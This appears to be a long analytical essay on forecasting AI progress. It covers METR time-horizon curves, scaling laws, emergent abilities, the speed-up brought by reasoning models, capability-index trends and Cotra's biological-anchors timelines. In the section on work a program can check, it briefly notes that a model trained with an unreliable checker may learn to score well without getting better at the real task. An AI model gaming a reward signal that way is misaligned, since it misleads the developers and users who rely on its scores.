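On a logarithmic chart, every doubling of the time horizon looks like the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this in October 2026 on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR fits its curve by assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, using one flexible curve for all the systems.

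Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length up to about two minutes and again from about 30 minutes, but hardly changed in between. Increasing a time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by predicting results on tasks they had left out of the fit. It did better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures, mostly because it better predicted results for systems with time horizons between two and 15 minutes. METR had tried flexible curves before and found no improvement, but it had fitted a separate curve to each system. Nguyen and Fithian think theirs improved predictions because all the systems shared one curve.

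They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into time, and the rescaled estimates matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly. They suggest that METR's method may in effect be measuring ability and labeling it in minutes and hours. If so, the trend would still be informative, but a system with a "ten-minute" time horizon would not necessarily succeed half the time on ten-minute tasks.

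Nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily with task length for tasks that take weeks. If it levels off again over some range of lengths, a slightly better model could have a much longer time horizon. If it rises steeply, the time horizon could barely increase even while models keep improving.

### Order, thresholds and future dates

Some facts are the same on every scale. In the example with four models, the fourth is ahead of the third whether one plots hours, logarithms or success rates. The date when a model first reached a four-hour time horizon also stays the same, because stretching or squeezing the vertical axis moves the threshold along with the data.

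These facts still depend on what the test measures and how well it measures it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None reached the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the capability index.

The fitting method can also change the order. Lewis points out that if one changes Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks into successes, its estimated time horizon falls by roughly a quarter, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. When a measurement is as uncertain as Mythos Preview's, nobody can tell whether the model had passed a threshold of, say, 24 hours.

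Future dates are different, because estimating them means extending the record, and the result depends on the scale. Suppose a forecaster extends the latest six months' gain in a straight line to estimate when the company in the example will have a model with a 64-hour time horizon. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate is 18 months, the time needed for three more doublings. On the scale of hours, it is seven years, at four more hours every six months. On the scale of the chance of completing a one-hour task, where a 64-hour time horizon corresponds to 97%, it is about eight months.

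A forecaster can test these scales against past data, extend the trend on whichever one has given the best forecasts, and then convert the answer back into hours. This doesn't require the scale to measure "true" ability. A straight line in hours would already have failed on the four models in the example, and a straight line in success rates soon passes 100%. On METR's real data, the logarithmic scale has worked well so far.

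It does require the trend to stay regular on that scale, and a short record isn't always enough to distinguish rival curves, as with the two curves for Lenski's bacteria. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a curve that eventually levels off. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

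## Does the pace hold when the form of AI changes?

A trend in AI ability may have stayed regular only because developers kept building the same kind of system. For several years, they mostly made language models larger and trained them on more text. In 2024 they began releasing a new kind of model, so forecasters can now check whether the old trend continued.

### An error that falls on schedule

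In the main part of its training, a language model works through a huge amount of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Researchers call its error *loss*. The loss on one word is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If p was 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if it was 1%, the loss is 4.6. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

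In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that this average falls very regularly as developers use more computing power. They called the relationship a *scaling law*:

loss = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computing used in training, while C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(loss) = α × ln(C₀) − α × ln(C)

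If α is 0.05, close to what Kaplan's team found, using 10 times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. The next tenfold increase cuts it by another 11%. Similar laws relate loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The line has to level off eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly, but it has held over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations.

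A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss before training it. But loss is an average over all the text, and any one ability affects very little of it. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to an addition problem, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 80% instead of 1%. Its loss on those words falls by ln(80), or 4.4, but its average loss falls by only 0.00004, which is too little for anyone to tell from the loss curve that the model has learned to add.

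### Surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave the first full account of this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. Other researchers had already made each point separately. The paper compares loss to the average temperature of a season, which is easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

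Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of these problems right. A version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%. The largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. Google's models for writing programs barely improved as they grew a hundredfold, but the next doubling in size raised the share of their programs that solved a given problem from 6% to 13%.

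Even after training a model, a developer may not know what it can do, because people find some abilities only when they happen to ask for them. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic.

Ganguli and colleagues thought the two properties together explained much of the industry's behavior. Scaling laws make it less risky to spend heavily on a larger model, since a company can calculate roughly what it needs to reach a given loss. But the company still can't predict which useful or harmful abilities the model will have.

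### Are the jumps real?

Researchers call abilities that appear suddenly in larger models *emergent*. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these abilities are hard to predict because smaller models all perform about equally badly, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate.

In *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. The addition test gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right. Suppose an answer has four digits and a model's errors on them are independent. If it gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴:

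| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all four right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8% |
| 53% | 7.9% |
| 95% | 81% |

The right-hand column is almost the same as GPT-3's record, but the left-hand column rises much more evenly. Multiple-choice tests can hide gradual improvement in a similar way. A model that raises the probability of the correct option from 20% to 30% scores no higher if it still assigns 35% to a wrong option.

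This argument explains how a jump could arise from gradual improvement, and it helps forecasters who have a finer measure to extrapolate from. But the jump is still real for someone using the model as a calculator, because a sum with three of its four digits correct is wrong. Forecasters also have to know which ability to measure. They can't plot the share of correct digits until they think to test addition, and choosing what to test requires some idea of the form progress will take.

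### Predicting a single ability

Some researchers have tried to predict scores on particular tasks directly from loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected the existing data on these attempts. After a suitable transformation, scores closely followed the expected straight line as loss fell in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

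Researchers forecast more accurately under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which accuracy on a task often followed a simple power law in training compute. But models that different companies trained with similar compute can vary widely in performance, because training after the main stage often brings out abilities a model already had. A company that controls the whole training process can probably forecast its next model's performance better than an outsider can. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes several more elaborate methods but still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

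Some abilities even get worse as models grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a public contest to find them, with a top prize of $100,000. Of the 99 entries, 11 won the smallest prize and none won a larger one. In one winning task, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistake. Larger models were more likely to correct the mistake, perhaps because they had learned more strongly what normal sentences look like. Another winning task is to finish a famous quotation with different words from the usual ones.

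On several winning tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose in still larger ones. On another, it rose and then fell. So a forecaster who knew the loss exactly and had tested a series of smaller models could still be wrong about whether the next model would do better or worse on a given task. Entrants had searched for these cases, so we can't tell from the contest how common they are. McKenzie and colleagues accept that lower loss generally improves performance on a wide variety of tasks.

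### Reasoning models

Scaling laws describe what happens when developers enlarge the same kind of model. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a *reasoning model*, meaning a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Other companies soon followed. Within a few months, developers were relying more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. They were also letting models use much more computing power to answer each question.

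Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested whether this change of form also changed the pace. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability built from several sets of problems
- an index built from WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

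For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves, where y is the measure and t is time in years:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies about pace |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | y = a + bt | Never changes |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | y = a + bt for each group | Constant within each group |
| A line with at most one bend | two joined lines, if the data favor a bend | Changes once or not at all |
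| Line with a logarithm | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at time t₀ |

They then backtested each curve. They fitted it to the first few models, measured how well it predicted the models of the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They chose six months as the main horizon before comparing the curves. A longer horizon would have been a harder test, but the record was too short for many such forecasts.

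Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and on those three the two separate lines gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and improved two to three times as fast. The result held when the researchers prepared the data in four different ways, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the study can't establish the exact rate. Like the early data on Lenski's bacteria, the record is too short to show which curve a forecaster should use over a longer period.

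The winning curve also relies partly on hindsight. Epoch AI divided the models into two groups because it was clear by then that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 had no second group to fit a line to. So the study is evidence that knowing the form of AI improves a forecast of its pace, at least once the new form has arrived.

### When did the trend bend?

Other estimates put the change at different times. Ho and colleagues used a program to find where a single bend best fit their capability index. It placed the bend in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning model. The best models improved by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. Epoch AI separately found a 90% acceleration on its own index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration on METR's time horizons in October 2024.

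The April date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause of the change, because the program had to join its two lines at the bend and so could not show a sudden jump. If reasoning models brought both a jump and a steeper slope, the new line, extended backward, would cross the old one before the jump. With these two slopes, a jump of only 0.14 units in September would put the crossing in April. The actual jump was probably at least that large, since o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 0.35 units higher than the best model of that June.

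Ho and colleagues also tested how easily their method could mistake noise for a change of pace. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace stayed constant. A ratio of 1.95 is therefore weak evidence of acceleration by itself, and it fell just short of their threshold of two. Epoch AI's later study is more convincing because it used several measures and judged the curves by how well they forecast.

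### Work that a program can check

Progress on WeirdML didn't speed up, and a single straight line fitted its whole record best. Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. It also suggests that progress stayed steady because developers have not been training models to work with as few attempts as WeirdML allows and no tools.

Epoch AI has a more general reason to doubt that all abilities sped up, which is that the three measures showing a speedup mostly test programming and mathematics. A program can check whether a proof is valid, a numerical answer is correct or software passes its tests, so a developer can give a model millions of problems and reward the correct solutions without paying anyone to read them. Nobody can check a research plan or legal advice as cheaply, and a model trained to score well with an unreliable checker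 may not improve at the real task.

WeirdML is poor evidence for this explanation, because a program can score its answers too. It suggests that gains depend on what developers train for, which doesn't include everything a program can check. Better evidence comes from work that people have to judge. Hong found that the models leading the capability index still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own staff. But that test doesn't show how fast models were improving at such work, because they could be far below the standard and still be catching up quickly. To find out, researchers would have to give the same tasks to models from before and after 2024 and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

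Two models can also reach nearly the same overall score with different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone who correctly forecast the overall score could not have inferred from it which model would be better at programming.

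### One model above the line

Anthropic tracks the pace of its own models with a version of Epoch AI's index that includes many of its internal tests. Until April 2026, the scores of its best models had followed a fairly straight line. Claude Mythos Preview, announced that month, scored well above that line. In the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks, Anthropic compared the slope of the line before and after a bend, which it tried placing at each of three earlier models. Progress after the bend was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which model it chose.

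The range is wide because few of Anthropic's tests were hard enough to measure the new model precisely. A different reasonable choice of tests could have raised or lowered its score. Anthropic warned that it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the part of the gain that it could identify to advances by human researchers, but it kept the details secret. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026), thought the model was above the trend because it was larger. Outsiders could therefore measure the change of pace, but they didn't know what change of form, if any, had caused it.

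Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic's line of smaller models, came out later in April. By Anthropic's figures, it was only about one point above the old trend line, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its result could show only that progress hadn't sped up for every kind of model.

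Claude Mythos 5, which followed in June, was a better test because it was the most capable model Anthropic had assessed. It scored 161.3, up 2.4 points from the highest score for any version of Mythos Preview, 158.9. That gain in about two months is almost exactly the old pace. At 4.3 times the old pace, the gain would have been about 10 points. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so they can't rule out a modest acceleration. Anthropic concluded that the old trend line had continued, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump.

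In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, becoming the first Opus model above the old trend line. Anthropic didn't think the pace had changed again but called the evidence inconclusive. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of two later models, reports that Mythos 5.1 was right on the trend since Mythos Preview.

A jump and a change of slope look the same at first, because both put one model above the line. After a jump, a forecaster should add the same few months to every later forecast, but after a change of slope, the old forecast's error keeps growing. A forecaster can tell which has happened only from later models, and one who changes the slope after every surprising model will often overreact.

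### What the change cost forecasters

Reasoning models seem to have brought both a jump and a steeper slope, so they are a harder case for forecasters than Mythos Preview. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast that extended the trend in their index from the autumn of 2024, just as these models arrived. They chose this moment as the worst case for the method. Every model that set a new record afterwards was a reasoning model. They found that the forecast would have "slightly underestimated" progress over the next year.

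The error was small compared with the level of the index, but not compared with the year's progress. A forecaster who used the slope from before the bend, 0.352 units a year, would have predicted only about half of the 0.689 units the best models gained that year. By Ho and colleagues' formula for converting their index into time horizons, that shortfall of 0.34 units makes the predicted time horizon too short by a factor of 3.5. The forecast for Lenski's bacteria had the same problem to a lesser degree.

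In late 2025, Ho and colleagues also made a forecast by extending their trend of 0.55 units a year to October 2028. This gave a score of about 4.4, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They converted it into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Those limits match their formula only if a week means 168 hours. In 40-hour working weeks, the forecast is about 71 weeks, with an interval of 11 to 126.

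One can already check the early part of this forecast against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method on a different scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale and 20 points apart on Epoch AI's, so 0.55 units is about 13 points. On Epoch AI's scale, the forecast is therefore about 164 for September 2026 and 166 for early November. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 166, close to the forecast. But in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, eight points above the forecast and about seven months ahead of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this also exceeded the earlier trend for reasoning models alone. Like Mythos Preview, Fable 5.2 could be the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

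Reasoning models sped up progress by a factor of about two or three on some measures, but the new trend was still regular enough to forecast six months ahead. A forecaster who had expected the old trend to continue would have correctly predicted that the best models would keep improving, but would have underestimated how quickly on those measures.

A change in the form of AI is unlikely to lower the best score, for the same reason that computing per dollar didn't fall when one kind of machine replaced another. Progress could still slow if the old form stopped improving and nobody found a replacement.

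A forecaster in early 2024 had no reason to expect the change and no way to know its size. Scaling laws couldn't provide either, because they describe how a given kind of model improves with more resources, and the new models used those resources differently. Once reasoning models appeared, a forecaster who recognized them as a new kind could have started a new trend line straight away, but would have needed several more models to estimate its slope.

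A forecaster can also allow for such changes without knowing what they will be. Epoch AI's index goes back to 2022 and includes one clear change of pace, or two if Fable 5.2 started another. If such changes come at random and this is their usual frequency, a three-year forecast period has a 50 to 70% chance of including one. That estimate relies on only one or two events, but even a much lower chance would matter. Ho and colleagues' interval for 2028 accounts only for uncertainty about the past slope, so it is too narrow for anyone who thinks developers might change the form of AI again before then.

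## Can a date be forecast without knowing how the machine will work?

Forecasting a date requires estimating how far AI has to go as well as how fast it is advancing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how far in terms of computing power. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is one of the fullest attempts to put a date on an advanced AI system without a design for one. "TAI" stands for *transformative AI*, by which she meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

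Cotra tried to estimate when somebody could afford enough computing to train such a system with roughly the methods researchers already had. To do that, she needed to know how much computing the training would take and how quickly developers would reach that amount.

### From brains to a date

The only working examples of general intelligence are biological, so Cotra used them as reference points, or "anchors". Her lowest anchor starts from the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. A brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, which makes 10^24 operations. Her highest anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all animals throughout evolution, about 10^41 operations, more than 90% of them in nematode worms.

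Three of the anchors in between assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a brain. The training it needs depends on how long it has to act before finding out whether it did well, so Cotra made separate estimates for seconds, weeks and years. Another anchor bases the number of adjustable parameters on the size of the human genome. According to Epoch AI, she gave her six anchors 90% of the weight and kept the other 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

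*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. Its midpoint is about 10^35 operations, twelve orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10^23 OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

Companies can close such a gap by spending more, and falling hardware prices let each dollar buy more computing. Researchers can also find methods that need less computing for the same result, which is *algorithmic progress*. Epoch AI explains how researchers often combine all this in one quantity:

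effective compute = computing used in training × gain in efficiency from better methods

If a new method halves the computing needed, the same machines provide twice as much effective compute. When effective compute grows by a constant factor g each year, the wait is:

years = log(computing needed ÷ computing used today) / log(g)

Cotra's growth rates changed over time. She expected spending, for instance, to rise quickly at first and more slowly later. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarized her results in *Biological Anchors* (2022). She gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

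### A price without a method

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argues with imaginary versions of people who had tried to forecast when AI would arrive without knowing how it would work. One of them is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected human-level AI for about 2010, based on the computing power of the brain.

Yudkowsky objected that nobody can get a date from an amount of computing without knowing what method will turn the computing into intelligence. Evolution and a competent engineer might need vastly different amounts of computing to reach the same ability. The first machine to succeed might contain large parts that weren't neural networks, in which case the quantities Cotra estimated wouldn't apply to it. He also suspected that enlarging GPT-3 would stop improving it not far above its existing level.

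He thought it safe to bet that somebody would eventually solve the problem, because brains prove that it has a solution. But he thought people almost never predict the timing of a new technology correctly until about two years beforehand, and often not even then.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra had not assumed anyone would build the machine her way. He argued that once a project can afford an expensive method, somebody will use that method or a cheaper one. On this reading, 2052 is a soft upper limit, and a change in the form of AI could only make the date earlier.

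This works only if the expensive method would succeed, and Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-3's design wouldn't. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to GPT's design probably would, given enough computing and decades of improvements. Cotra also claimed more than his argument can support. She treated her median as a rough central estimate, because a shortage of suitable training data or slow safety testing might delay the machine after the computing became affordable. An upper limit on a machine's cost doesn't rule out such delays.

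### How Cotra's assumptions turned out

Nobody can score the forecast date until such a machine exists, but people can already check the assumptions behind it. Alexander (2026) checked them in February in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that Cotra had been largely right about the form AI would take. Developers had kept improving neural networks by training them with more computing power, the scaling laws had mostly held, and no rival approach had replaced neural networks. He counted two breaks in the trends. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew, and time horizons began growing faster in 2024.

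Her growth rates did much worse. Alexander used figures from John Crox, who had drawn on Epoch AI's data to check a later version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson. The expected figure for computing in this table is the one the other two expected rates imply:

| | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
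| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |
| Time for twelve orders of magnitude | 22 years | 12 years |

Counting from 2020, the gap closes in 2042 at the expected rate and in 2032 at the measured rate. Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's more elaborate model, the model's forecast for human-level AI moved from the early 2040s to about 2030.

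Most of the difference comes from algorithmic progress. Correcting that rate alone shortens the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only the growth in computing shortens it to 18. But the expected rate of 3.6-fold a year may make the original forecasts look more accurate than they were. In Davidson's model as first published, effective compute grew only about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take 30 years, and algorithmic progress would account for only a little over half of the shortfall.

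An error in the growth rate accumulates every year. Cotra would have had to overestimate the computing needed by a factor of about 300,000 for the wait to shrink from 22 years to 12 at the expected rate. The amount needed still matters, because her estimate spanned 20 orders of magnitude, which take 36 years to cross at the expected rate and 19 at the measured one.

Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. By 2019, developers needed 44 times less computing to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The computing needed had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't aim directly at a machine nobody had built,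 as they could at a better image-recognition score, and might have to solve several separate problems to reduce the computing it needed.

The argument was reasonable, but it made the forecast worse. Even the unadjusted rate would have been too low, implying a wait of about 18 years. According to Alexander, this was because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for a task like matching AlexNet but still had plenty of room to improve at the frontier. He cites later work that found rates differed by a factor of 10 between easy and hard tasks.

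Two critics had noticed the weak point. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly attacked Cotra's reliance on Moore's law, but he briefly added that her algorithmic forecast depended on a single paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, complained that she used single values for rates she should have treated as uncertain. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those Alexander says forecasters now consider most likely.

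### Did the form stay the same?

In a published reply, one critic disputed Alexander's verdict on form, arguing that reasoning models were exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had been talking about. OpenAI had used roughly 100 times as much computing for each numbered GPT model as for the one before, but probably no more than about 10 times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. Cotra's scale covers only the computing used in training, so it missed the gain from longer reasoning. A commenter defended her by arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so developers could make this gain only once. He thought it was worth about two years of progress.

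Effective compute is so flexible that both sides can use it to describe the same events differently. If reasoning makes a model as good as one trained with 10 times the computing, a forecaster can record a tenfold gain in efficiency. This helps someone who wants to forecast pace without knowing form, but it also means that no new method could count as evidence against measuring effective compute, as long as somebody could work out how much computing the method saved. The measure is therefore useful for forecasting only if it grows regularly, and Cotra's forecast of its growth was wrong by a factor of three a year.

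The critic also objected to averaging the anchors. Combining rough guesses can work well, but only if none of them is hopeless. If you multiply five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five instead of 32. Alexander defended the anchors by pointing out that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so dropping them barely changes the date. The critic thought that if a procedure counts nematodes to estimate how much computation a program needs, its other estimates shouldn't be trusted either.

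The complaint about the anchors is fair, but it doesn't explain the error Alexander found, which was in a growth rate and would have been there with any anchor. The critic's conclusion that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong also leaves out a guess Yudkowsky got wrong, since larger models kept improving well beyond GPT-3.

### How fast do AI methods improve?

Since so much of the date depends on algorithmic progress, it would help to know its rate. Ho and colleagues estimated it from their capability index, using this equation:

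C = k × ln(F) + b

C is a model's capability and F is the number of operations used in training. The constant k measures how much extra computing helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. The best models usually have both better methods and more computing, so it is hard to separate the two effects. Ho and colleagues therefore looked for models that differed in size but not in method. They found three such families among Meta's Llama models, and the average k across them was 0.168.

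With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same gain through computing alone would have required e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much, so the computing needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to k. If extra computing helps only a little, better methods must have caused more of the past improvement. The Llama 2 family gives a rate of about four and the Llama 3.1 family about 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from one, which means no progress at all, to 50. Suppose the computing used in training grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Alexander's figures. Cotra's twelve orders of magnitude then take:

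| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years needed |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| 3-fold | 12 |
| 6-fold | 9 |
| 50-fold | 5 |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in a narrower range, all between about 3× and 4× per year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match a capability an earlier model had already reached falls by 16× to 60× per year. A commenter replied that this range depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of computing inefficiently. Matching such a model with much less computing looks like a big advance in method, even if other developers could already have done it.

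The rate may also depend on how much computing power researchers have. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers for *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The design might save about 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A review published by Epoch AI found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing power to develop and test.

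This is a problem for Cotra's method, since she forecast growth in computing and efficiency separately and multiplied them. If companies stopped buying chips, researchers would probably find fewer improvements too, and growth in effective compute would slow by more than her formula suggests. Anyone who uses the measured rate of 10.7 assumes that both trends will continue together.

### A statement from inside a laboratory

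Jared Kaplan, whose team described the scaling laws in 2020, is now chief science officer of Anthropic and can see data that outsiders have to estimate. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high, although he still considered computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

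A run of 10^26 operations is 1,000 times Alexander's figure for GPT-3, so the computing used for those Claude models had grown at most about 3.2-fold a year since 2020. But Kaplan said only "most", and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic might have used more for its largest models, such as Mythos and Fable.

Kaplan's data also show how much developers can gain after the main stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 also had nearly equal losses, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored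 only 137.

Kaplan published this while arguing against an OpenAI proposal to pace AI development partly by limiting loss, so he had a reason to stress what loss doesn't measure. He also gave no rate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is lower than his wording suggests. They calculated that better methods alone would raise the capability index by about 0.3 units a year, just over half the 0.55 units a year for the best models overall.

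If outside estimates of computing have been too high, outsiders have also credited computing with too much of the progress and methods with too little. This matters for anyone repeating Cotra's exercise, because journalists and analysts can count data centers and chip orders, but companies keep their best methods secret. An outsider can measure the total pace quite well and still have a poor idea of what is driving it.

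### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not show what AI will be able to do with it. Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI, argues that extending past trends is often the more reliable way to forecast progress on tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks AI can't do at all, Erdil thinks extending trends fails badly. When every model scores close to zero on a test, a straight line through the scores might put success decades or even centuries away, even if a new method is about to make the task easy.

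Erdil's best evidence is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2016. The table doesn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which people considered central to AI by 2025. A forecaster could have correctly extended every trend in the table and still missed these four abilities.

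Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started from estimates that language models could affect 20% of tasks and that automation would be worth paying for in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Savings of about 15% on those tasks come to 0.7%. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for better versions of the language models people already had. Its weakness is that Acemoglu held the 20% fixed for a decade.

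For tasks AI can't do yet, Erdil prefers to start from the brain. A brain's worth of computing and a lifetime's worth of training and data must be enough for any mental task a person can do, provided the learning algorithm is good enough. He thought developers already had the computing and, for most tasks, the data, but lacked the algorithm. Evolution had found one in at most about 10^45 operations.

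He then treated every order of magnitude between the computing developers had already used and 10^45 operations as equally likely to be the one at which they would succeed. If they had used 10^30 operations so far, 15 orders remained. He expected the total to grow about 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers three of the 15 and gives a 20% chance. He halved this to 10% in case the model was wrong, but said the true chance should be significantly higher because developers have options that need less computing than evolution did.

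The 20% depends on the width of the range. With an upper limit of 10^40 instead of 10^45, the same reasoning gives 30%. Erdil also uses a biological anchor, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to his estimate too, as does Karnofsky's defense that somebody may find a method that needs less compute. Erdil also relies on extrapolation, because the 1,000-fold increase is a forecast of pace.

But his approach can suggest something about the form AI will take. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first on tasks where it has plenty of data and where evolution hasn't given people especially efficient algorithms. People have had far longer to evolve good eyesight and coordination than scientific reasoning, so he expected science to be easier to automate than many economists thought. A forecaster who only extended existing scores would have had no reason to rank scientific reasoning as easier to automate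 than eyesight and coordination.

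## Have forecasters done better on pace than on form?

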